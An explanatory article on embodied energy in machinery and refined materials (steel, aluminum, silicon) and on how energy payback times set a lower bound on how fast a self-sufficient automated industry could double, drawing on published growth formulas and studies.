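# Embodied energy of machinery and the energy limit on how fast automated industry could double

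## What embodied energy has to do with the speed of automated industry

Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a product, starting with the extraction of its raw materials. For a steel beam, it includes the diesel in the mine's trucks, the coal in the blast furnace, the electricity at the rolling mill and the fuel for transport between them. Most of that energy has turned into waste heat by the time the beam is in use, but it is still counted as embodied in the beam. Engineers usually state embodied energy in megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg) and use it, for example, to check whether a layer of insulation will save more energy than was used to make it.

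The figure also helps show how fast an industrial economy could grow. Suppose machines did all the work of mining ore, refining metal, generating power, and building factories and more machines. A shortage of workers would no longer limit output, but energy might, because it takes energy to make the steel and silicon in a new factory and to build the power plant that runs it. How fast could such an industry copy itself if it had to supply all the energy itself?

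Labor currently limits how fast industry can grow. Binder (2026) observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that however cheap machines become, nobody can manufacture workers, so beyond some point a new factory would stand empty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost.) Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If machines could staff the factories, and factories could build those machines, far more of the output could go into new capacity, which would then help build still more.

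Automated industry would probably copy itself as a whole, rather than through individual robots each assembling a twin. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect many kinds of machines, spread over a set of factories, to make parts for one another and reproduce only collectively. Many of these machines would look nothing like a person. The industrial base that doubles therefore consists of mines, refineries, factories, robots, vehicles and power plants. It is energy-self-sufficient if its own power plants supply all the energy it uses, including the energy for making more power plants. By this definition, it can take in sunlight and ore from outside, but not electricity from another grid.

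In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimated that robots building robots with today's physical technology might double in number in about a year. Binder reached a similar figure for the output of a fully automated economy. A reader commenting on the online version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can generate as much energy as it took to make them. For today's silicon panels, that also takes about a year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, a 2026 essay on the energy side of the problem.

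### Units and terms

Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and a watt is one joule per second. A megajoule (MJ) is a million joules, and a gigajoule (GJ) is a thousand megajoules. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, the energy that one kilowatt delivers in an hour, which equals 3.6 MJ. One kilowatt of continuous power delivers 86.4 MJ a day, or about 31.5 GJ a year.

Energy figures can depend heavily on where along the supply chain the energy is measured. The *Annex I Glossary* (2022) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, defines primary energy as the energy in resources as they exist in nature, such as coal, uranium or wind. Delivered energy, which the glossary calls final energy, is what reaches the user as electricity, heat or fuel. A power plant that turns 40 percent of its coal's energy into electricity burns 2.5 MJ of primary energy for each megajoule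 it sends out, before any losses in the wires.

Solar power has no fuel to measure, so analysts have to choose a convention for counting its primary energy. The IPCC counts a megajoule of solar electricity as a megajoule of primary energy. Solar analysts more often count the fuel that other plants on the grid would have needed to produce the same electricity, which would be 2.5 MJ using the coal plant's figures. Neither choice is wrong, but comparing numbers across the two conventions can give an error of more than a factor of two.

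The choice directly affects the energy payback time, which is how long a power plant must run to produce the energy needed to build it. The standard formula for solar plants comes from *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic* (2020) by IEA PVPS, an expert group under the International Energy Agency. The numerator is the primary energy used for materials, manufacturing, transport, installation and disposal. The denominator is the electricity the plant generates in a year, divided by the grid's efficiency to convert it to primary energy, minus the yearly energy for upkeep.

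A hypothetical solar installation takes 3,000 MJ of primary energy to make, generates 1,200 MJ of electricity a year, and needs no upkeep. On a grid with an efficiency of 40 percent, generating 1,200 MJ of electricity takes 3,000 MJ of fuel, so the payback time is one year. But an industrial base that runs wholly on solar power has no coal plants left to displace, and it has to build the next installation with the 1,200 MJ it gets each year. How long this takes depends on what the original 3,000 MJ consisted of. If it was all coal burned in power plants to make electricity for the factory, the factory used only 1,200 MJ of electricity, and the payback time is still one year. If it was all gas burned in furnaces, and electric furnaces need as much energy as the gas supplied, the payback time is two and a half years. Real installations fall between the two. Delivered energy is therefore the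 right measure for a self-sufficient base, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* uses it for the same reason, though most published payback times use primary energy.

A related measure is the energy return on investment, or EROI, which is a plant's lifetime energy output divided by the energy spent building and running it. Economists have used it to ask whether an energy source can sustain growth at all. Most economic models of robots and growth leave energy out, as Lemoine (2025) points out in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, although scarce energy would tend to stop the growth those models produce. Lemoine's model includes energy and sorts its sources by how people obtain them. Biomass slows growth because the supply of land to grow it is fixed. Coal can hold output per person steady but cannot by itself raise it, since a mine needs labor, machines and energy for as long as it produces.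 Solar panels, by contrast, are manufactured goods that yield energy for years after they are made. If robots make the panels, and robots and energy make the robots, then output per person can keep growing without any new technology, provided the EROI is high enough.

On the model's assumptions, EROI determines whether growth can continue, but it is a poor guide to how fast. If neither needs energy for upkeep, a plant that takes one year to produce the energy used to build it and lasts 25 years has the same EROI, 25, as a plant that takes four years and lasts a century. An industry that relied on the first kind could expand roughly four times as fast, because it would recover its energy sooner and could use it to build more plants.

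The speed of growth is commonly given as a growth rate or a doubling time. An industrial base that grows continuously at a rate *g* per year is larger by a factor of *e*^(*gt*) after *t* years, and it doubles every 0.69/*g* years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 2 percent a year, a familiar rate for a rich economy, doubling takes about 35 years. Doubling every year requires a continuous growth rate of 69 percent a year, which is below 100 percent because capacity added early in the year helps build more capacity later that year.

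### Why energy sets a floor and not a forecast

The limit follows almost entirely from the conservation of energy. The energy embodied in new capital has to be supplied before the capital exists. A self-sufficient industrial base can supply only the energy its own plants produce, so the energy embodied in the capital it adds in a year cannot exceed its energy output for that year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* illustrates this with a solar panel that takes 100 MJ to build from raw materials and yields 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. Each day, a field of these panels produces a tenth of the energy that went into building it, so the field can grow by at most a tenth a day, even if glass, labor, land and everything else were free. An economy that draws all its power from such panels cannot keep growing faster than the panels do. It might grow faster for a while by running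 its other machines on less power, but not for many doublings.

The energy limit sets a minimum doubling time, because everything the calculation ignores makes growth slower. Some of the energy will go to purposes other than expansion, machines wear out and need replacing, and a half-built factory produces nothing. The actual doubling time could be twice the minimum or a hundred times the minimum, and the energy budget alone is not enough to determine which.

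An energy-limited doubling time is a lower bound on how long automated industry would take to double, not a prediction. The IPCC distinguishes predictions from projections, which depend on stated assumptions, such as those about future technology, that may never come true. The energy limit is a weaker claim than a projection. Even if all its assumptions hold, it only rules out faster growth, and does not show which slower rate will occur or whether anyone will build such an industry.

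The floor also depends on the technology used, since making the same panel with half the energy would halve its payback time. And it applies only to an industrial base that supplies its own energy, which a young one need not do. Forethought expects a period in which owners convert existing factories to making robots, and those factories would presumably keep drawing power from the existing grid. If one robot embodies 6 GJ, ten million of them embody as much energy as two one-gigawatt power plants deliver in a year. The world could spare that much, but it could not spare enough for an industry as large as its present one, let alone several times larger. Once the base reached that size, it would have to build its own power supply about as fast as it built everything else.

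### One robot and one kilowatt

The figure of 6 GJ is for a humanoid robot that weighs 60 kg, assuming it embodies 100 MJ of delivered energy per kilogram. This equals 6,000 MJ, or about 1,670 kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt running day and night supplies 86.4 MJ a day, so it takes about 70 days to supply the energy for one robot.

The 100 MJ/kg is a round number chosen for illustration, and the time required is proportional to it. In *Stuff II*, a book chapter available online from Life Itself, the physicist David MacKay used 10 kilowatt-hours, or 36 MJ, per kilogram to estimate the energy embodied in imported goods, though he suspected that this was too low for machinery and electrical equipment. The robot would take 25 days at 36 MJ/kg and about seven months at 300 MJ/kg. The time depends just as much on the average power supplied. A solar panel rated at one kilowatt reaches that output only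 in strong sun, and if nights and clouds reduce its average to a fifth of that, the 70 days become nearly a year.

Seventy days would be a badly misleading doubling time for automated industry, because the robot is only a small part of what has to double. The factories must double too, and conventional figures for embodied energy include little or nothing for them. Under the IEA PVPS guidelines, for instance, analysts include the equipment that makes solar panels only if they have the data. This omission matters little in a slow-growing economy. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 robots a year and itself embodies 6,000 GJ. Over 20 years it makes 20,000 robots, so its embodied energy adds 0.3 GJ to each, a twentieth of the robot's own 6 GJ. But an industry that doubles within a year needs a second plant by the time the first has made 1,000 robots. The plant's energy is then spread over only those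 1,000 robots, which adds 6 GJ to each and doubles the total. Forethought makes the same point about money. If owners now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling every 12 months would make the factory cost per robot ten times as high.

The same difficulty applies to the mines and smelters that supply the factory, and to the plants that build the mining trucks and furnaces. The chain also has no clear end, because a steelworks is itself made largely of steel.

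A self-sufficient base would also have to build its own power plant, and the calculation above leaves out the energy this takes. If the plant needs a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it, it embodies 31.5 GJ for each kilowatt it supplies, more than five times as much as the robot. Each kilowatt would then take about 14 months to provide the energy to build one robot and one more kilowatt of supply, not counting any energy for factories or mines.

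## How a payback time becomes a limit on growth

One kilowatt of generating capacity takes about 14 months to supply the energy for a robot and a second kilowatt of capacity, which is the payback time of a very small industrial base. The same arithmetic works for a base of any size. Let *S* be the energy embodied in the whole base, including its mines, smelters, factories, robots and power plants, and let *P* be the energy its power plants deliver in a year. *S* divided by *P* is the whole-system payback time in years, which is how long the base must run to produce as much energy as it embodies.

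### The growth formula

Only part of the energy goes into building capital. If *f* is the reinvested share, the base has *fP* a year for this purpose, and it has to replace worn-out equipment before it can grow. Suppose a fraction *d* of the base, measured by embodied energy, wears out each year. Replacing it takes *dS*, and growing at a rate *g* takes another *gS*. The budget is therefore

*fP* = (*g* + *d*)*S*, or *g* = *f*/(*S*/*P*) − *d*.

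An industrial base with a whole-system energy payback time of two years that reinvests half its energy output can build equipment equal to a quarter of itself each year. If 5 percent of the base wears out each year and has to be replaced, the base grows by 20 percent a year and doubles in about 3.5 years. If it reinvested only a tenth of its output, all of that energy would go to replacing worn equipment and growth would stop.

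If all the energy goes into new capital and nothing wears out, the energy-limited doubling time is 0.69 times the whole-system payback time, or 1.4 years in this example.

The reinvested share includes electricity for a furnace or a welding robot if the product is part of a new factory, because that electricity becomes part of the factory's embodied energy. The rest of the energy goes to other uses, such as heating homes or making consumer goods. An industrial base that only expanded could have a reinvested share close to one, though its owners would presumably want it to produce other things eventually.

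*S*/*P* is the sum of two times. The first is the energy embodied in power plants divided by *P*, which is the ordinary energy payback time of the power supply, including any storage and power lines. The second is the energy embodied in everything else divided by *P*, which is the time the plants need to supply the energy for the machinery. For the one robot and one kilowatt, the first is 12 months and the second is a little over two months.

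Reducing the energy needed to build power plants shortens only one of the two parts. If each part is one year, halving that energy reduces the total from two years to a year and a half, which cuts the minimum doubling time by a quarter. Even if the power plants took no energy to build, the minimum doubling time would fall only by half.

### Counting factories once

An analyst can include a factory's embodied energy in *S*, as part of the stock of capital, or spread it over the products the factory makes, but doing both counts the energy twice.

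Suppose a base has 10,000 of the 6 GJ robots from the earlier example, made in the same kind of plant, which embodies 6,000 GJ and makes 1,000 robots a year. To double every year, the base must currently be making 6,900 robots a year, so it needs 6.9 plants. The robots embody 60,000 GJ and the plants 41,400 GJ, for a total of 101,400 GJ. At a growth rate of 0.69 per year, expansion takes about 70,000 GJ a year.

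Spreading the energy for new plants over the robots gives the same answer. New plants take about 28,600 GJ a year, or 4.1 GJ for each new robot, and 6,900 robots at 10.1 GJ each again come to 70,000 GJ. (The extra 4.1 GJ is less than the 6 GJ in the simpler example earlier because new plants start making robots before the year is over.) But using 10.1 GJ per robot and also including the plants in *S* counts the plants twice and gives almost 99,000 GJ, which is about 40 percent too high.

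Counting factories as stock is simpler when the published figures for products leave factories out, but it makes *S* depend on the growth rate. With growth of 2 percent a year and no robots to replace, the same 10,000 robots would need only a fifth of one plant. An estimate of *S* from a slow-growing economy may therefore include too few of the factories that make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* instead spreads factory energy over products, assigning more to each product as the growth rate rises.

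### Energy spent before capital starts work

The growth formula treats capital as if it started working the moment the base spent energy on it. In practice a smelter may refine the copper for a power plant months before the plant produces anything. This delay is the lag, *L*, and it makes growth more expensive. By the time the new capital starts work, a base growing at rate *g* will be larger by a factor of *e*^(*gL*), and it will need additions in proportion to its new size. But the smaller base of today has to supply the energy for them. If the base reinvests all its energy, nothing wears out and the payback time is *t*, the growth rate satisfies

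*g* · *t* · *e*^(*gL*) = 1.

The equation can't be solved for *g* with ordinary algebra, but *g* can be found by trying a few values. With a payback time of one year and no lag, *g* is 1 and the base doubles in 0.69 years. With a six-month lag, *g* falls to 0.70 and doubling takes about 0.99 years. With that lag, the base has also put 42 MJ into capital that is not yet running for every 100 MJ embodied in working capital.

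With wear at rate *d* and a lower reinvested share *f*, the equation becomes *fP* = (*g* + *d*)*S* · *e*^(*gL*). In the earlier example, where the base doubled in 3.5 years, a six-month lag lengthens the doubling time to 3.9 years. Lags matter less when growth is slow because the base changes little during the lag.

The opposite holds for very short payback times. Panels that pay back their energy in ten days could double in number in a week if they started working as soon as the base spent the energy to make them. With a six-month lag, doubling would take about 59 days, more than eight times as long. This is still shorter than the lag because most of the capital would be under construction at any moment. Cutting the energy needed to make equipment therefore shortens the doubling time less and less unless construction also becomes quicker.

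A single lag is a simplification. If builders spend energy evenly over a year of construction, the average lag is about six months, plus the time to produce the materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* gives each step in the supply chain its own lag and applies the exponential factor to each separately, so a slow step matters little if it uses little energy.

### Solar breeders and growing fleets

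In the 1970s, engineers at Solarex, a solar manufacturer in Maryland, worked on a version of this problem under a NASA-sponsored contract. In *Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays*, Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues (1977) described a "solar breeder", a panel factory that would run entirely on its own solar panels. It would sell some of its output and add the rest to its roof to make more. They estimated that the payback time for an ordinary panel was 6.4 years under average conditions in the United States, down from 40 years for panels made for use in space. The industry's goal was about one year.

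The breeder's roof supplied the energy for the factory's own processes, but the factory bought equipment, some materials and its first panels from outside, so it was not self-sufficient in the sense used here. Lindmayer and colleagues treated the energy embodied in these purchases as a debt, which the electricity from the panels it sold gradually offset. They called the date when the sold panels had generated enough electricity to offset the whole debt the "cross-over time".

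For a breeder that sells every panel, they derived a formula. If *D* is the part of the payback time due to the factory's own energy use and *N* is the part due to purchases, then

cross-over time = *N* + √(*N*² + 2*ND* + 2*D*²).

The doubling time is 1.4 times the payback time if the factory makes everything itself, and approaches twice the payback time if nearly all the embodied energy is in what it buys. With 1977 technology, it would have been between 9 and 13 years.

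Lindmayer and colleagues simulated a breeder that kept some of its panels, because it was too complicated for a formula. Their model had up to nine production steps, with batteries, varying weather, stores of half-finished goods and equipment that wore out. They compared several rates of expansion for a hypothetical near-term technology that used less energy. When the breeder kept 20 percent of its output, its energy debt rose steeply, roughly in step with the energy from the panels it had sold. At 30 percent, the debt stayed larger than the energy from sold panels throughout the 30-year simulation.

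The panels in that last run were as good as the others, but the factory was buying materials and machines faster than the panels it had already sold could generate the energy used to make them. A self-sufficient base could not do this, because it would have no outside industry to supply the missing energy.

*Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth* (Gutowski, Gershwin and Buonassisi, 2010) defines a critical growth rate, at which a growing fleet of power plants yields no net energy. If the fleet grows faster, it consumes more energy than it produces, even if each plant would eventually produce many times the energy used to build it. When *S* in the growth formula covers only the power plants, *f* equals one at the critical rate. For plants that have a four-year payback time and do not wear out, the critical rate is 25 percent a year.

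Gutowski and colleagues also identified an optimum growth rate, at which net energy production is largest. The growth formula shows why one exists. If wear and lags are ignored, a fleet with a payback time of two years that grows at 50 percent a year uses all its output to expand and leaves none for other uses. Without growth, it supplies ten years' worth of its initial output over ten years. The best rate over that period is about 37 percent a year, which supplies almost 28 years' worth. Maximizing the energy available for other uses therefore requires reinvesting about three-quarters of the fleet's output.

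The solar industry appears to have exceeded its critical rate for several years. Golden (2013), in *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, reported an analysis by Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University, who compared the electricity from all the world's solar panels with the energy used to make and install new ones. They concluded that the panels probably produced more energy in 2012 than the industry used. Five years before their study appeared, the industry had used 75 percent more energy than it produced. They expected it to make up its energy deficit since 2000 between 2015 and 2020.

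A follow-up on the Wind Systems magazine website extended the method to wind farms and storage and listed its three inputs: the energy needed to build a unit of capacity, the yearly output of that unit, and the growth rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the payback time, and multiplying that by the growth rate gives the fraction of the industry's output that goes into expansion. With a payback time of three years and growth of 40 percent a year, the fraction is 1.2, so the industry would need 20 percent more energy than it produced.

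Dale and Benson's projections show how strongly the payback time affects this fraction. They calculated that if the solar industry kept growing at its current rate, panels could supply about 10 percent of the world's electricity by 2020. At the payback times of 2013, making and installing new panels would then take 9 percent of the world's electricity, or nine-tenths of the industry's output. If the energy needed per panel kept falling at its existing rate, Golden reported, the industry would use less than 2 percent for the same growth, or less than a fifth of its output.

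### Doubling times for different power plants

Ioannis Kessides of the World Bank and David Wade of Argonne National Laboratory asked how fast each kind of power plant could multiply while also supplying society with energy. In *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure* (2010), they derived a doubling time from the reinvested share, which is an economic choice, and five properties of the plant: how much energy it takes to build a unit of capacity, how much of that capacity is used on average, what share of the output goes into running the plant, how long it takes to build, and how long it lasts.

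The first three properties combine into a payback time, *t*. If *c* is the average construction time and *T* is the plant's lifetime, their growth rate is

*g* = ½ [√((1/*c* + 1/*T*)² + (4/*c*)(*f*/*t* − 1/*T*)) − (1/*c* + 1/*T*)].

The formula looks more complicated than it is. It is the solution of

(*g* + 1/*T*)(1 + *gc*) = *f*/*t*,

which is the growth formula with a wear rate of 1/*T* and an extra factor for construction time. The doubling time is 0.69/*g*, as before.

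Kessides and Wade took most of their inputs from a 2002 International Energy Agency study of Japanese power plants. They assumed a 30-year lifetime and a reinvested share of 20 percent, and chose the construction times themselves. The last column shows their results where they had newer data.

| Plant type | EROI | Payback time (years) | Construction time (years) | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time with newer data (years) |
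|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 17 | 0.09 | 4 | 1.1 | – |
| Natural gas | 21 | 0.09 | 4 | 1.1 | – |
| Coal | 6 | 0.15 | 4 | 1.3 | – |
| Nuclear | 24 | 0.11 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Hydroelectric | 50 | 0.45 | 4 | 3.3 | – |
| Wind | 6 | 3.39 | 1 | 28.5 | 4.8 |
| Solar | 5 | 4.76 | 1 | 82.9 | 8.3 to 27.5 (rooftop) |

Two of these results do not follow from the inputs. The formula gives about 1.6 years rather than 1.3 for coal, and about one year rather than 0.8 for nuclear power with the newer data.

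Coal and wind make the most useful comparison, and Kessides and Wade (2011), in *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, built their published paper around it. Both have an EROI of 6, yet one doubles in little more than a year and the other in 28. Building a coal plant takes only 0.4 percent of its lifetime output, while mining and shipping its coal take 16 percent, spread over the plant's life. A wind farm needs almost 11 percent of its lifetime output before it produces anything. (Neither EROI counts the energy in the fuel itself, so the short doubling times for fossil plants assume that the coal, oil and gas keep coming.)

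Kessides and Wade described the 2002 inputs for wind and solar as "considerably outdated", especially for wind, and noted that Japan does not have the world's best sites for either technology. The old inputs give wind turbines a payback time of 3.4 years and a doubling time of 28.5 years. Using the average EROI from studies of operating turbines, they estimated a payback time of just under one year, which reduced the doubling time to 4.8 years.

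The change is this large because so little of the output is reinvested. When only a fifth of the output goes into new turbines, and those turbines take 3.4 years to generate the energy used to make them, more than half of the reinvested energy goes to replacing old turbines. For the solar panels in the table, the share is almost four-fifths. A slightly shorter payback time can therefore greatly increase the energy left for growth. With a payback time of one year and the other assumptions unchanged, solar power would double in 4.9 years, or in 1.2 years if all its output were reinvested.

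Real industries have grown faster than these limits by drawing on other energy sources. According to Kessides and Wade, the old inputs would allow wind power to grow by at most 23 percent a year by reinvesting all its energy output. The world's wind capacity grew by between 28 and 42 percent a year from 1998 to 2002, with fossil and nuclear plants supplying the extra energy.

The results for fossil and nuclear plants have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how construction times are assumed to vary. The factor (1 + *gc*) applies when construction times vary randomly around an average, so some plants start producing almost at once and speed up growth. This is why oil plants that take four years to build on average can double every 1.1 years. If every plant took exactly four years, the factor would be *e*^(*gc*), and doubling would take 1.7 years. For nuclear plants that all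 took six years, the doubling time would be 2.4 years instead of 1.5. The choice hardly matters for wind and solar power, which grow slowly in the table and are quick to build.

Kessides and Wade also counted only the energy supply, leaving out the steelworks and robots that an automated industrial base would have to include in *S*. But they left 80 percent of the energy for society, and a base that existed mainly to expand could reinvest much more. Their doubling times therefore can't be used as estimates for automated industry, but the formula still applies if the power plant's payback time is replaced with that of the whole system.

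### When solar panels can sustain growth

All these formulas assume that only energy is in short supply. In a 2025 working paper, Lemoine, an economist at the University of Arizona, asked when an economy would behave this way. Lemoine uses "energy-fueled growth" to mean a steady rise in output per person that comes from energy alone, without any improvement in technology.

One route depends on whether energy can replace the workers and machines that make solar panels. If it can replace them easily enough, panel makers use relatively more energy as it becomes abundant, and in the long run the other inputs no longer limit panel production. The equation for energy output then has the same form as the growth formula, with a growth rate equal to the reinvested share times the energy a panel yields each year per unit of energy used to make it, minus the rate at which panels wear out.

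In this version of the model, growth in energy per person also requires a payback time shorter than one divided by the sum of the wear rate and the rate at which people discount the future. If panels wear out at 4 percent a year and people discount at 2 percent, the limit is about 17 years, and somewhat less if energy is a poorer substitute for other inputs. Today's panels repay their energy far sooner, but people and factories help to make them. The limit applies to panels made with energy alone. Nobody has made one, and it is hard to see how anyone could without machines of some kind.

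The other route, through robots that make both panels and more robots, is more plausible. In the long run, panels and robots have to grow at the same rate, because extra energy is of little use without robots to use it, and extra robots need power. In Lemoine's model, panels can sustain this growth with a lower energy yield if robots are better at making robots or last longer.

If energy cannot readily replace other inputs and there are no robots to replace people, even productive panels only keep output per person constant, and unproductive ones make it fall because the economy cannot spare enough energy to maintain its energy supply.

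Growth in the paper's simulations is much slower than the doubling times above suggest. In the run with energy-fueled growth, which used the first route, output per person rises by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year, mainly because people still help to make the final goods. Energy per person grows faster, but only part of that growth reaches output. If energy had a tenth of the weight of labor in production, output per person would grow an eleventh as fast as energy per person. An economy that had also automated the production of final goods would not be slowed in this way.

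Lemoine links both routes to EROI, but defines EROI for a whole economy at one moment instead of for a power plant over its life. This EROI is one plus the ratio of the yearly increase in energy output to the energy reinvested that year. By this definition, the base in the earlier example, which reinvests half its energy to grow by 20 percent a year, has an EROI of 1.4. If the base's power plants had a payback time of two years, lasted 20 years and needed no energy for upkeep, their lifetime EROI would be 10.

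For energy per person to grow, this economy-wide EROI has to exceed one plus the population growth rate, with a larger margin for faster growth. In Lemoine's simulation of energy-fueled growth, it falls to about 1.05 while energy becomes ever more abundant, because the economy is investing so much of its energy in producing more. A falling economy-wide EROI is therefore not always a sign of the "net energy cliff" that many energy analysts worry about, where energy production takes so much energy that little remains for anything else.

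## Energy needed to refine steel, aluminum, copper and silicon

The growth formula depends on *S*, the energy embodied in the whole industrial base. Most of the base's mass consists of a few refined materials. According to *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013), steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminum account for most of the energy that industry worldwide uses to make materials. An automated industry would need little paper, but it would need copper for motors and wiring, and silicon for solar panels and chips.

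The figures in this section are for delivered energy unless stated otherwise. They include the heating value of any coal or other carbon used as an ingredient, because a self-sufficient base would have to supply that carbon or find a substitute.

### Steel

Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, so making iron means removing oxygen. Most steelworks do this with coke, which is coal that has been baked without air. In a blast furnace, the coke burns to carbon monoxide, which takes the oxygen from the ore and leaves molten iron with too much carbon in it. A basic oxygen furnace then blows oxygen through the iron to burn off the excess carbon. This route makes 72 percent of the world's steel and used about 24.2 MJ/kg in 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel*. That figure excludes mining, preparing and transporting the raw materials, which account for about a tenth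 of the total energy, according to *Energy use in the steel industry* from worldsteel, the industry's trade association. Including them brings the figure to about 27 MJ/kg.

Coal supplies 70 to 80 percent of the energy. Up to three-quarters of the energy in the coking coal goes into the blast furnace, where the coke removes oxygen from the ore, provides heat and props up the ore so that gas can flow through it. The rest heats the plants that prepare the coke and ore, or leaves the coke ovens as a combustible gas that fuels later steps. Electricity supplies 10 to 15 percent, so counting it as primary instead of delivered energy changes the total by less than a tenth.

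An industry that ran only on solar power would have to replace the coal used in steelmaking. Worldsteel notes that steelmakers are experimenting with hydrogen, which removes the oxygen from iron ore as water. The reaction requires 54 grams of hydrogen per kilogram of iron. Splitting water to make a kilogram of hydrogen takes about 180 MJ of electricity, so the hydrogen accounts for about 10 MJ per kilogram of iron. Heating the ore and melting the iron would bring the total to perhaps 13 MJ/kg, excluding mining, or little more than half of what the coal route uses.

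### Aluminum

Aluminum takes more energy to make than steel because it binds to oxygen more tightly. Each kilogram takes about five kilograms of bauxite ore. A refinery dissolves the bauxite in hot caustic soda, filters out the unwanted minerals and bakes the rest into alumina, which is pure aluminum oxide. The International Aluminium Institute's *Life Cycle Inventory Data and Environmental Metrics for the Primary Aluminium Industry* (2022) reports that refining used 10.7 MJ per kilogram of alumina in 2019, about 85 percent of it from coal and gas. A kilogram of aluminum needs about 1.9 kg of alumina, so refining adds about 20 MJ per kilogram of metal, and mining adds very little.

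A smelter then dissolves the alumina in a bath of molten salt at about 960 °C and passes an electric current through it. Liquid aluminum collects at the bottom, and the oxygen combines with the carbon anodes and leaves as carbon dioxide. China made 56 percent of the world's aluminum in 2019, and the International Aluminium Institute's data show that its smelters used 484 billion kilowatt-hours to produce 35.8 million tonnes. That is 49 MJ/kg. The institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* defines smelting power to include losses from converting alternating to direct current and the power for pollution controls, but not the power for casting the metal or making the anodes.

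Smelting also consumes the carbon anodes as fuel. The reaction uses at least 333 grams of carbon per kilogram of aluminum, and smelters put in about 500 grams, some of which they recover as stubs. At 33 MJ per kilogram of carbon, the anodes add between 11 and 16 MJ per kilogram of aluminum, which brings the total for refining and smelting to 80 to 85 MJ/kg. The World Economic Forum gives about 70 MJ/kg, which is close to the total without the anodes.

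Most of the smelter's electricity becomes heat. Each aluminum atom needs three electrons, which fixes the charge at 10.7 million coulombs per kilogram, so every volt across the cell adds 10.7 MJ/kg to the electricity used. Carbon lowers the voltage needed for the reaction itself to only about 1.2 volts. Real cells run at a little over four volts, and the difference drives the current through the bath and electrodes. Some of the resulting heat keeps the bath molten, but all of it eventually escapes.

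The primary energy needed to make aluminum varies widely with where it is produced. The International Aluminium Institute calculates that a kilogram takes 162 MJ of fossil energy on average, 193 MJ if every step takes place in China, and only 45 MJ if Canadian smelters make it from South American alumina. The Canadian smelters use about as much electricity as the others, but theirs comes from dams, and this measure counts only fossil fuels. A solar-powered base would also have a low fossil energy figure, but it would still have to generate 49 MJ of electricity for every kilogram of aluminum it smelted.

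### Silicon

Silicon is made from quartz, which is silicon dioxide. An electric arc furnace heats the quartz with coal, charcoal and wood chips to around 2,000 °C, and their carbon removes the oxygen. This typically uses 11 to 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of silicon, or 40 to 47 MJ, and the carbon contributes roughly another 30 MJ. The product, called metallurgical-grade silicon, is about 99 percent pure. That is good enough for aluminum alloys but not for solar cells, which work poorly if they contain even a few parts per million of some metals.

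To purify the silicon, a chemical plant reacts it with hydrogen chloride. This makes trichlorosilane, a liquid that is easy to distill because it boils at 32 °C. In the Siemens process, the usual method, the purified vapor flows with hydrogen over thin silicon rods at about 1,100 °C, and fresh silicon slowly builds up on them. The rods must stay hot for days while losing heat to the chamber's cooled walls. Purification takes around 50 to 60 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or about 200 MJ. A newer method grows silicon on small beads floating in hot gas, which wastes less heat and can cut electricity use by more than half.

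This purified material, polysilicon, consists of many small crystals. Most solar cells need a single crystal, so another plant melts the polysilicon at 1,414 °C and slowly pulls a crystal out of the melt, using roughly another 110 MJ/kg.

The cumulative energy is therefore about 75 MJ/kg for metallurgical-grade silicon, 280 MJ/kg for polysilicon (allowing for some loss of material) and 390 MJ/kg for the crystal. About four-fifths of the crystal's energy goes into purifying and crystallizing material that was already 99 percent silicon. Sawing the crystal into wafers turns a good part of it into dust, which raises the energy per kilogram of wafer. Making chips from the wafers takes far more energy again.

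### The least energy that physics allows

For most materials, better technology could not reduce these figures to almost nothing, because splitting a compound takes at least as much energy as its formation could have supplied as useful work. This minimum is the compound's Gibbs energy of formation, which chemists have measured for thousands of compounds. Dividing it by the mass of metal in the compound gives the thermodynamic minimum energy needed to extract the metal, per unit mass.

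A mole of hematite, the most common iron ore mineral, has a Gibbs energy of formation of 742 kJ (ignoring the minus sign that tables give it) and contains 112 grams of iron. Since a kilojoule per gram equals a megajoule per kilogram, the calculations are short:

- Iron from hematite: 742 kJ / 112 g = 6.6 MJ/kg
- Aluminum from alumina: 1,582 kJ / 54 g = 29 MJ/kg
- Silicon from quartz: 856 kJ / 28.1 g = 30 MJ/kg

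These values assume that the ore and the metal are both at room temperature. A blast furnace has to be much hotter, but an ideal plant would recover all the heat from the cooling metal and use it to warm the next batch of ore. The minimum is also the same whatever form the energy takes. In an aluminum smelter, for example, the burning anodes supply about 11 of the 29 MJ.

Real plants use more energy partly because they lose heat. A steelworks recovers some heat from its gases, but the slag and hot steel usually cool in the open air.

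Plants also use more than the minimum energy because reactions need an extra push to run at a useful rate. A process that used only the minimum would run infinitely slowly. A smelter could save electricity by sending less current through each cell, which would lower the voltage. But each cell would then make less aluminum, so the smelter would need more cells, which take energy to build. A fast-growing industry has little time to recover that energy, so it may do better with a fast, wasteful plant than a slow, efficient one.

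The gap between the theoretical minimum energy and actual use is largest for purification. Removing 1 percent of ordinary impurities from silicon takes a theoretical minimum of about 0.005 MJ/kg. The Siemens process uses about 40,000 times as much because it converts all the silicon into another compound and back to remove them.

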